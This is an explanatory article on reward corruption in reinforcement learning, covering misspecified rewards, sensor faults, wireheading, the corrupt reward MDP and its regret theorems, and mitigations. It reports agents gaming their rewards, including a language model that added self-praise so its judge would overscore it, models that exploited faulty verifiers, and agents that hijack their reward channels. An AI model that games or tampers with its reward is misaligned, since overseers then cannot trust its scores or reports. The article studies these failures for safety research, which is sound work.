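# The reward corruption problem: misspecified rewards, sensory errors and wireheading

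## Reward, and the gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted

The reward corruption problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. The program's designers choose the reward to represent a task they have in mind, but the program learns only from the reward. If reward and task performance diverge systematically, a program that gets better at collecting reward may get no better at the task, or may get worse. A badly written scoring rule, a faulty sensor, or the program's interference with its own score can cause this. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proposed studying all these causes as a single problem.

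### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the program that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to bring in more reward. The goal is to maximize total reward over the long run, so a good policy may accept a low reward now to get larger ones later.

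The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the possible states and actions, gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and specifies the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the agent does not need the earlier history to choose well.

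Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the idea with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, drive home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

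The designers chose the −3. If they had left it out, the robot would lose no reward when it needed rescuing, and the policy that collects the most reward would never drive home to recharge. Searching on a low battery brings in more cans if the charge holds, and if it fails, people carry the robot back and recharge it anyway. The robot would have learned to maximize its reward, but it would be a nuisance to the people who had to keep rescuing it.

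Sutton and Barto set two conditions on this scheme. First, the rewards must indicate what the designers want. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose. Second, the agent must not be able to change how the reward is computed at will, because the reward defines its task. The mathematics assumes both conditions, but in a real system someone has to ensure that they hold.

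### Who or what issues the reward

In a video game or a simulated robot, a short program usually computes the reward from the state. A person can also watch the agent and score it by hand. Developers of large language models have added other methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and this reward model supplies the reward during training. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifier, which checks an answer and turns the result into reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the common forms, which are an exact match with a known answer or a set of unit tests that the code must pass. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers still have to decide how much reward to give a correct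 answer, and whether to reward style, consistency or length as well.

Many tasks have no answer to check against. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation as examples. For such tasks, developers now often write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model judge each answer against it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed, varied the judge, and found that the choice of judge meaningfully changed the trained policy. In practice, the judge is part of the reward function, even when developers treat it as an implementation detail.

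*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a detailed example of such a reward, used to train a language model to predict what an environment will return to an agent. A model judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and this gives a reward of five times the average, from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a verifier also gives 25 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the developers combine the judge and verifier rewards in a ratio of nine to one. The judge sees only the prediction, not the model's reasoning, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot raise the score.

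In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following complex instructions, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it high reward that it had not earned. The developers added criteria that told the judge to look for this kind of self-evaluation, and they report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments.

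### The path from intention to learning

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "reward process" for everything that produces the agent's reward. This typically includes the implemented reward function, a mechanism that collects its input data, and sometimes a way for the user to update the function. Reward can go wrong at several points on the path from the designers' intention, through this process, to the agent's learning. The table traces this path for a language model with a rubric and for an imaginary office-cleaning robot, the running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

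| Point on the path | Cleaning robot | Language model with a rubric | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | A clean office | An answer that does what the user asked | The designers cannot state exactly what they want |
| Reward function | A program that gives points when no mess is in view | The criteria and the judge that applies them | The function rewards something other than the task |
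| Input | The camera image | The text that reaches the judge | The information is false, or the agent alters it |
| Reward signal | The number that goes to the learning algorithm | The judge's score | A fault or the agent changes the number on the way |
| Learning | Actions that earned points become more likely | Answers that scored well become more likely | Training strengthens whatever earned the number |

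In reward misspecification, the reward function works as written but rewards something other than the intended task. In a sensory error, the function is sound, but the information reaching it or the signal leaving it is wrong in some states. In wireheading, the agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself high reward.

Some failures can be attributed to either the reward function or its input. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. One can blame the function for depending on the sight of mess rather than on mess itself, or equally blame the input, which the robot has cut off. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's reliance on imperfect perception to confirm the state of the world, which leads designers to reward what the agent perceives.

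Reward is also produced in the same world in which the agent acts. In the mathematics, it comes from outside. But as Amodei and colleagues observe, even something as abstract as the score of a board game has to be computed in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle reach that hardware. Sutton and Barto's condition that the agent cannot change how reward is computed therefore has to be met through engineering.

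Learning, at the end of the path, makes small errors large. The policy optimises the reward as implemented, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and not the intent that the designer imagines. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) offers a measure that makes the effect visible. Write Δ(s, a) for the reward used in training minus the true reward, for action a in state s. The misalignment of a policy π is the average size of that gap over the states and actions the policy visits:

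L(π) = E[ |Δ(s, a)| ]

Suppose an environment has a hundred states, and the reward is correct in all of them except one, where it is too high by 1. A policy that visits all states equally often has a misalignment of 0.01, while a policy that has learned to stay in the faulty state has a misalignment of 1. The reward function is the same in both cases, but in the second, training has moved the agent to the state where the reward is wrong.

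### The definition of 2017 and its four examples

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward (ṙ), which expresses what the designers want, from the observed reward (r̂), which the agent receives. The reward corruption problem is to learn to optimise the true reward, at least approximately, when the observed reward may be corrupt. Their formal model adds to the MDP a corruption function that determines, for each state, which observed reward a given true reward turns into.

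They open with four examples:

- An agent in a boat-racing game circles in a lagoon and hits the same targets over and over, which gives it a high score while it loses every race.
- A household robot finds that water from the shower shorts out the sensor that reads its reward, so that it observes the maximum for as long as it stands there.
- An intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and awards itself the maximum.
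- An agent that infers its goal by watching a human supervisor systematically misreads what the supervisor does in one state, and concludes that the state is much more desirable than it is.

Only the boat race comes from an actual experiment. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which describes the experiment, attributes the failure to the general problem that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do, so designers use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

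The errors in these examples are systematic, unlike random noise, which most reinforcement learning methods can handle. If a state's true reward is 0.5 and the readings scatter evenly around 0.5, the agent can visit the state many times and average the readings. Averaging doesn't help when the readings centre on the wrong value. The boat's loop gives a high reward on every lap, so each lap makes the agent more confident in an estimate that is badly off. Corruption can also make the observed reward too low. If a sensor reads too low in one room, a cleaning robot will learn to neglect that room, however much good it could do there.

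The true reward is a concept used in analysis, and designers seldom have it written down. If they did, they could use it as the agent's reward. In the boat race it might be the boat's final position or its time over the course. Everitt and colleagues leave this open because it depends on what the designers intended. Developers usually can't compare the observed reward with the true reward exactly, as a theorist can, so they have to notice problems in other ways, such as by watching the boat.

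### What the definition added

Most earlier work concerned wireheading. Everitt and colleagues cite Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's 2011 work on self-delusion, and writings by Nick Bostrom and Roman Yampolskiy from 2014. Ring and Orseau's central device was a "delusion box". *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes it as letting an agent alter its own observations and so get the illusion of maximal reward.

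The new definition was wider than its nearest forerunner, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). In that paper's model, a supervisor looks at the state and issues an inner reward, and a "self-delusion function", which depends on the state, turns it into the reward that the agent observes. This function is nearly the same as the corruption function introduced a year later. But Everitt and Hutter assumed that the two rewards are equal unless the agent deliberately deludes itself. They called this assumption very natural, since practitioners take it for granted that the agent receives the reward they provide. They also assumed that the supervisor issues exactly the right reward for every state.

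The 2017 paper dropped both assumptions. The shower robot doesn't need to plan to deceive itself, because it comes across a fault by chance. In the boat race, the agent receives exactly the reward the game's program issues, and the error is a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what they told the program to count.

Amodei and colleagues had already argued that one can discuss such accidents productively without assuming a superintelligent machine. They traced reward hacking to six sources: wireheading, goals that the agent can only partly observe, the bugs that come with any complicated system, learned reward functions with abnormally high values for some unusual inputs, feedback loops, and Goodhart's law. In their example of a feedback loop, an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. They conceded that such failures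 might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or that developers could often correct them without much harm, but they expected worse from more complicated reward functions and from agents that act over longer periods. The self-praise in *AdvancedIF* supports their argument that these accidents can be studied in ordinary systems. It also supports their concession, since the developers caught the problem early and repaired it.

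Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans. But if the designers reward the robot for using bleach, it could earn that reward by pouring bleach down the drain, and bleach use would no longer indicate how much it cleans.

Researchers differ on how widely Goodhart's law applies. Amodei and colleagues list it as one of six sources of reward hacking, whereas *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that studies often treat all reward hacking as a case of it. Everitt and colleagues remark that a literal reading would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning, because reward could then measure success only for an agent that was not trying to earn it. They prefer a softer version, in which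 reward remains a good measure as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard. Even on the wide reading, the law explains why an agent ends up where the reward is wrong but does not identify the fault, so a designer still has to find out whether to rewrite the reward function, replace the sensor or protect the channel.

### Corruption, hacking and tampering

Reward corruption is any systematic difference between observed and true reward, whatever its cause. Reward hacking is any behaviour that gets an agent high observed reward without doing the intended task. Reward tampering is narrower, and occurs when the agent improperly influences some part of the process that produces its reward, including the inputs and the human feedback. Wireheading is the best-known case. The boat race involves corruption and hacking but no tampering, since the boat circles without altering the scoring program.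 An agent that hijacks its reward channel is doing all three. The sensor that reads too low in one room involves only corruption.

Authors do not use these terms consistently, and the meaning of "reward hacking" varies most. Everitt and colleagues cite Hutter's 2005 book as using it for what others call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues used it as a generalisation of wireheading, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* applies it to failures in which optimising a proxy leads to unintended outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* says reward hacking occurs whenever the proxy reward is far above the true reward for some action in some state. This definition applies even if no agent ever takes that action, so it is close to reward corruption, except that it excludes cases where the observed reward is too low.

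The term "specification gaming" also has no settled meaning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats it as another name for reward hacking, and says designers have to revise what they reward if the reward signal is flawed, and repair the environment if it has bugs or missing rules. It acknowledges that the boundary between these cases is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two terms, using "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what they do once in use.

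Reward tampering has the firmest definition, in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues. They use reward hacking, reward corruption and specification gaming as terms for an agent obtaining unintended reward for any reason. They distinguish tampering from these because it requires improper influence on the reward process itself, so merely gaming a badly written reward function does not count. Three of the paper's four authors, Everitt, Krakovna and Hutter, also co-wrote the 2017 paper, which classed the boat race and the hijacked channel together.

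## The formal model of corrupt reward and its impossibility results

In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues extended the Markov decision process to study how well an agent can do when its reward may be corrupt. They used the extended model, called the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), to prove two negative results. If every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee good performance. Even if corruption is rare and most states are rewarding, two natural agent designs can end up with almost the lowest true reward available.

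### The corrupt reward MDP

A CRMDP has six parts, ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩:

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- R is a finite set of possible rewards, all between 0 and 1.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Ṙ is the true reward function, which gives each state s its true reward Ṙ(s).
- C is the corruption function, which takes a state and a true reward and returns an observed reward.

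Without C, this is an ordinary MDP. The corruption function can act differently in each state, so Everitt and colleagues write C_s for the way it acts in state s. The observed reward is then

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

A state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its true reward. Otherwise, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. Rewards range from 0 to 1 for convenience, but the results also hold for other ranges. Defining rewards on states rather than actions loses little generality, because the state can include the agent's last action.

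The agent chooses its actions based on the history of states, actions and observed rewards. The true reward Ṙ is not part of that history and is used only to evaluate the agent. With the observed reward R̂ as its reward function, the agent's situation looks like an ordinary MDP, and standard methods can find the best policy for R̂. However, that policy may be a poor policy for Ṙ.

The agent also starts without knowing which CRMDP it is in. Everitt and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a class of CRMDPs, built from sets of possible transition functions, true reward functions and corruption functions. Each combination of the three is a possible "world". When designers make an assumption about corruption, they remove some worlds from the class.

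Each of the three failures corresponds to a choice of C. For the robot whose reward sensor shorts out in the shower, C_shower(r) = 1 for every true reward r, and C leaves the reward unchanged in all other states. In the boat race, C leaves the reward unchanged along most of the course but turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward in the lagoon, even though nothing in the game malfunctions. For wireheading, C returns 1 in every state where the agent has taken over its reward channel. C specifies how far the observed reward is from the true reward in each state, but not why they differ.

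C_s has a value for every possible true reward, although each state has only one true reward. If showering has a true reward of 0.1, then C_shower(0.1) is the reward the robot observes, and C_shower(0.9) is what it would have observed if the true reward had been 0.9. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) leaves out these hypothetical values and lists only the observed reward of each state. The two versions are equivalent, but the hypothetical values help prove the first negative result.

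### Why systematic errors are harder than noise

Averaging removes noise that scatters evenly around the true reward. An agent can also cope with some biased errors if they are random and follow the same pattern in every state. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) studies rewards that flip at random in this way. Suppose the true reward is always 0 or 1, a true 1 appears as 0 in 20% of readings, and a true 0 appears as 1 in 10% of readings. Averaging then gives the wrong reward for both kinds of state, 0.8 where the true reward is 1 and 0.1 where it is 0.

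An agent that knows the two error rates can correct for them. It replaces every reading of 1 with 9/7 and every reading of 0 with −1/7. The averages then come out right:

- Good state: 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1
- Bad state: 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0

The 7 comes from 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, the share of the signal that remains after the noise. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still finds the best policy with rewards corrected like this, but it needs more data. In their bound, the amount of data grows with 1 divided by the square of that share, which is about a factor of two in this example. If the two error rates add up to 1, the readings carry no information and the correction fails.

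This method doesn't help the robot in the shower. The sensor's error rate is 100% there and zero in the kitchen, so no single pair of rates describes both rooms. When Wang and colleagues don't know the error rates, they estimate them by comparing repeated readings of the same state. That comparison can't reveal the fault in the shower, because the sensor returns 1 every time, just as it would if the true reward were 1.

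Systematic errors also differ from random ones because an agent can learn to visit the states where they occur, while the rate of random errors stays the same whatever the agent does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfectly accurate verifier and using it to train language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Moderate random errors slowed the training but hardly changed the final result. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

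*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that fall as 85.6% correct with the sound verifier and 0.6% with the faulty one. When the trigger word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random errors usually only slow training, although they also reduce the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. In one experiment they review, a model scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after clean training. A different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

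A verifier with a lower error rate before training can even produce worse results. Egashira and colleagues let a verifier accept wrong answers close to the right one, on either side, then halved this margin by accepting them on one side only. This reduced errors at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because the one-sided verifier pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

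The direction of the error matters too. Verifiers that systematically rejected some correct answers usually only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese. Corruption that lowers the observed reward is therefore less harmful when the agent can earn the same true reward another way.

### Regret

Since the observed reward may be wrong, it can't serve as the measure of success. Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best agent that knows its environment. Write Ġ_t(μ, π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect over t steps in world μ. The regret of π in that world is

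Reg(μ, π, t) = max_π′ Ġ_t(μ, π′) − Ġ_t(μ, π)

where π′ ranges over all policies. Suppose the kitchen has a true reward of 0.8 per step and the shower 0.1, and a robot can go to either room at every step. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the kitchen collects 80 and a robot that stays in the shower collects 10. The second robot has a regret of 70, or 0.7 per step. It cannot work this out for itself, because it never observes the true reward.

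The worst-case regret of a policy is its regret in whichever world of the class suits it least:

Reg(M, π, t) = max_μ∈M Reg(μ, π, t)

where M is the class. A low worst-case regret is a guarantee, since it means that the agent does reasonably well whichever world it turns out to be in. For long periods, the useful figure is the average regret per step. An agent that makes mistakes while it learns and then behaves perfectly has an average regret that shrinks towards zero. If the average stays well above zero however long the agent runs, more experience is not solving the problem.

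(Everitt and colleagues' definition of regret also counts the reward of the starting state, but their proof leaves it out. Leaving it out makes the totals below come to exactly t.)

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The first negative result takes its name from theorems by David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) on optimisation. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then, for any policy π and any number of steps t,

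Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ max_π̌ Reg(M, π̌, t)

The maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. Any agent, however well designed, has a worst-case regret at least half that large.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world that looks the same to the agent but has the opposite true rewards. In the example of the robot with two rooms, the shower has a faulty sensor that always reads 1, and the kitchen sensor works. The mirror world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption function so that the readings stay the same.

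| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward in the original world | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The robot receives the same readings in both worlds, so it cannot tell them apart and behaves the same way in each. The next table shows what three kinds of behaviour earn over 100 steps. The best possible total is 80 in the original world, from staying in the kitchen, and 90 in the mirror world, from staying in the shower.

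| Behaviour | True reward, original | True reward, mirror | Regret, original | Regret, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 10 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Always in the kitchen | 80 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Half the time in each | 45 | 55 | 35 | 35 |

In each row the two totals add up to 100 and the two regrets add up to 70. The robot can lower its regret in one world only by raising it in the other, so it can't guarantee a regret below 35. The general proof follows the same steps:

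1. Take any world μ with true reward function Ṙ and corruption function C. Its mirror world μ⁻ has the same transitions, the true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) in each state, and the corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The mirror world is in the class because the class contains all such functions. Even spacing ensures that 1 minus a possible reward is also a possible reward.
2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), which is the observed reward in the original. Any policy π therefore receives the same data in both worlds and acts in the same way.
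3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If π collects G in the original world over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let H be the highest total that any policy can collect in the original world, and L the lowest. The policy that collects L there collects t − L in the mirror world, which is the highest total possible in that world.
5. The regret of π is H − G in the original world and (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L in the mirror world. The two add up to H − L, so at least one of them is half of H − L or more.
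6. Now choose the original world so that H − L is as large as possible. H − L is then the largest regret that any policy can have anywhere in the class, and the worst-case regret of π is at least half of it.

The two-room table shows only one pair of worlds, and the full class contains worse pairs. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0, the regrets in that world and its mirror add up to 100, so no robot can guarantee a regret below 50. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to choose its room achieves exactly 50.

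Everitt and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one. This is true if the random agent is the coin-tossing robot, which chooses its room at random, but it can fail if the agent chooses its actions at random. Suppose nine of the robot's ten actions lead to the kitchen and one leads to the shower. A robot that chooses its actions at random then spends 90% of its time in the kitchen, so its regret is 90 if only the shower has any true reward. The coin-tossing robot is still guaranteed a regret of at most 50.

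Under the theorem, a robot has no reason to prefer any source of reward over another. If it avoids the shower because the reward reading there might be false, and bakes cakes in the kitchen instead, the reading for cakes might be the false one. Running for longer or using a better learning algorithm does not help, since the proof holds for any number of steps and any learning algorithm.

An obvious objection is that mirror worlds are far-fetched. The mirror of the two-room world would require the kitchen sensor to report 0.8 for a room worth 0.2, and most people would assume that a sensor works until they had reason to doubt it. Everitt and colleagues largely accept this point. They call the theorem unsurprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward, and they take it as a reason to state exactly what connection one assumes.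 Wang and colleagues, for instance, can correct their flipped rewards without contradicting the theorem because they assume the flips are random.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to work out what a person wants by watching what they do. The same behaviour can come from many combinations of goals and ways of planning. Even with a reasonable preference for simplicity, an observer can't separate the true combination from others that would lead to high regret. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about values that observation alone can't supply. Their result concerns behaviour rather than reward signals, so it doesn't prove that simplicity fails in a CRMDP, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

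Knowing where the errors are can greatly reduce the number of questions an agent must ask. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) also constructs two environments whose rewards differ only in the contexts where human feedback is systematically biased. If something flags those contexts, the agent can concentrate its questions there, and the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

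### Assuming that corruption is limited

Everitt and colleagues suggest two assumptions that rule out the most extreme worlds. The first, limited reward corruption, is that the designers have made some states safe, so the observed reward there is certain to be correct, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. A safe state might be one in which the robot is back in the laboratory and engineers have checked its sensors. Normally, q would be a small fraction of the risky states. If q is 0, no state is corrupt. If there are no safe states and q is the total number of states, the assumption rules out nothing.

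Setting q = 1 rules out the mirror world in the two-room example, because both of its readings are wrong. The robot still can't tell which room is better. If it observes 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, either reading might be false. The true rewards could be 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, or 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues reject the alternative assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, because none of their examples satisfies it. In the shower and lagoon examples, the agent observes a high reward when the true reward is low or zero.

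Their other assumption is that the environment is easy, which has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- In every state, some action allows the agent to stay there.
- High true rewards are common among the risky states. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of those states have a true reward below δ.

With ten risky states, for example, at most five can have a true reward below 0.5, and at most two can have one below 0.2. None can have a true reward below 0.1, because less than a tenth of ten states is less than one state. In general, each of n risky states has a true reward of at least 1/n.

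The third part excludes environments where an agent could find a rewarding state only by luck. An example is an environment where every state has a true reward of 0 except one, and corruption makes that state's observed reward 0 as well. Faulty verifiers can cause the same difficulty in language model training. Egashira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rejects every answer in some subject gives the model nothing to learn from in that subject.

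Everitt and colleagues say that outside toy problems, an agent usually can't stay wherever it likes. They assume it can because this makes a negative result stronger. Agents that fail even under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in harder environments.

### Two agents that learn from evidence

The second negative result is about two idealised Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each world in the class and revises them as it gathers evidence. Everitt and colleagues write b(μ) for the initial probability of world μ and require it to be above zero for every world, so that the agent never rules out the true world in advance.

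The RL agent maximizes the observed reward that it expects, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible:

π_RL = argmax_π Σ_μ b(μ) Ĝ_t(μ, π)

Here Ĝ_t is the expected total of observed reward over t steps, and "argmax" means the policy that makes the sum largest. This agent is an idealised version of ordinary reinforcement learning. In simple settings, Q-learning approaches the same behaviour if it runs for long enough.

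The CR agent, short for corrupt reward agent, maximizes the true reward that it expects:

π_CR = argmax_π Σ_μ b(μ) Ġ_t(μ, π)

The CR agent treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. If it concludes that the reward it observes in the shower is probably false, it stays away. One would expect it to do much better than the RL agent, particularly when few states are corrupt and most states are good.

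Both agents explore first. The RL agent then uses what it has learned to seek high observed reward, while the CR agent seeks states whose true reward is probably high. Computing either policy exactly is infeasible in most practical settings, so the two agents stand in for the algorithms that approximate them.

### Why both agents can fail

According to the second result (Theorem 16 in the longer version of the paper), there are classes of worlds that satisfy both assumptions in which the RL agent and the CR agent have an average worst-case regret that approaches

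1 − 1/n

where n is the number of risky states. The true reward can't be higher than 1 or, in the risky states, lower than 1/n, so an agent that stays in one of those states can't do any worse. Everitt and colleagues give the formula in the shorter conference version with the number of all states in place of n, but the published proof supports the count of risky states.

The proof is easiest to follow with ten rooms, at most two of which are corrupt. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or walk to any other room. The robot visits all ten rooms and observes a reward of 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1.0 in room 10. The following two worlds, among others, fit these readings.

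| | Room 1 | Rooms 2 to 9 | Room 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt | 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 |

The RL agent goes to room 10 and stays there because that room has the highest reading. If rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt, the agent earns a true reward of 0.1 at every step, while an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 1.0 in room 1. The average regret is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. This world satisfies both assumptions, since only two rooms are corrupt and the true rewards are still spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0.

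Suppose the CR agent's initial probabilities reflect the fact that broken sensors often return the maximum, so it distrusts the reading in room 10 and settles in room 9. In one possible world, rooms 1 and 9 are corrupt, room 9 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1.0, so the regret is again 0.9. An even more suspicious CR agent that chooses room 1 has a regret of 0.9 in the world where every reading is correct.

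The same argument works for whichever room the CR agent prefers. The agent has already visited every room, and further visits only repeat the same readings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so no other room's reading can contradict a false one in room 9. Safe rooms do not help either if their rewards are all low. The robot would gain nothing by retreating to them, even if a hundred more were added, each worth 0.1.

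Even very rare corruption can have this effect. If two of 1,000 rooms are corrupt (0.2%), the average regret can reach 0.999. The bound gets worse as the number of rooms grows, because the worst room can be worse.

The theorem requires that the CR agent's initial probabilities make it prefer a single state once it has visited them all. Almost any choice of probabilities does this, although some very uniform ones leave a tie. The theorem shows only that such classes of worlds exist, not that every class is like this. It doesn't apply when the designers know exactly how observed reward depends on true reward, since they can then undo the corruption.

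How much the result should worry a designer depends on whether worst-case regret is the right measure. By definition, the CR agent minimizes expected regret when worlds are weighted by its own probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate and corruption is rare, it will usually choose well. Worst-case regret counts an unlucky case, such as the swapped rooms, as much as any other.

Everitt and colleagues argue that such cases should be taken seriously because an agent that searches for the highest reading will tend to find sensors that read too high. It is therefore more likely to end up in a corrupt state than it would be if those states were scattered at random. In the shower and the boat race, for example, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers. The argument applies most directly to the RL agent. A CR agent with realistic expectations about faults would allow for some of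 this effect, but it would still lack the data to identify the faulty room.

The proof depends on two features of these agents, both of which can be changed. The agents get information about a state only from that state, and decoupled feedback would give them another source. They also commit to a single preferred state, which quantilisation avoids by choosing at random among the states with high observed reward.

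### Assuming that true rewards change gradually

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not the only way to make the problem easier. Mancuso and colleagues assume that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, while corruption produces sudden jumps, and they call a CRMDP with these properties "spiky". The designer supplies a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards must satisfy

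|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly each one conflicts with the others under this rule, then marks them as corrupt in that order until it reaches one that has no conflict with the unmarked states. For each marked state, the agent ignores the reading and uses the lowest reward consistent with the rule and the unmarked states. Mancuso and colleagues proved that the algorithm identifies exactly the corrupt states in a spiky CRMDP. If at least one optimal policy avoids those states, the agent also learns a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

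They tested the method on two small grids. In the first, the true reward rises to 10 at a goal in one corner, while two other corners show a reward of 11 but are worth only 6. A standard learning algorithm went straight to one of the corrupt corners and earned a true reward of 48 on average. With the corrections, it earned 64, the same as when it was given the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 practice episodes instead of about 31,000. In the second grid, some corrupt squares lay on the best route, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the method again earned 64.

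In the ten-room example, this assumption could mean that the rooms are in a row and the true rewards of neighbouring rooms differ by at most 0.1. The world in which rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt is then impossible, because the true reward would have to fall from 0.9 in room 9 to 0.1 in room 10. The robot can therefore safely stay in room 10. But if the designer is wrong and those two rooms are corrupt, the algorithm will not detect it, because the readings rise smoothly from 0.1 to 1.0. The robot will still settle in room 10, with a regret of 0.9. This protection against corruption depends on the designer's choice of distance, which the agent cannot check from its rewards.

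### What the model leaves out

In a CRMDP, the corruption in a given state stays the same over time, whatever the agent does. Everitt and colleagues list as an open question what happens when corruption changes over time and the agent can influence it, for example by building a delusion box around itself.

The model can still represent wireheading if the set of states is enlarged, so that "kitchen with the channel intact" and "kitchen with the channel rewired" count separately. But this makes it hard to keep q small, because a single act of tampering affects every room the robot enters afterwards. A house with ten rooms would have twenty states, and all ten of the rewired ones could be corrupt. The assumption of limited corruption suits faults that stay in one place.

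The model also has a finite number of states. In the proofs, the agent can visit every state and record the reward observed there before it decides where to stay. A robot in a real building never sees exactly the same scene twice, and a language model rarely produces the same long answer twice. Such agents have to generalise from past cases to new ones. Everitt and colleagues leave open how their results would extend to infinitely many states.

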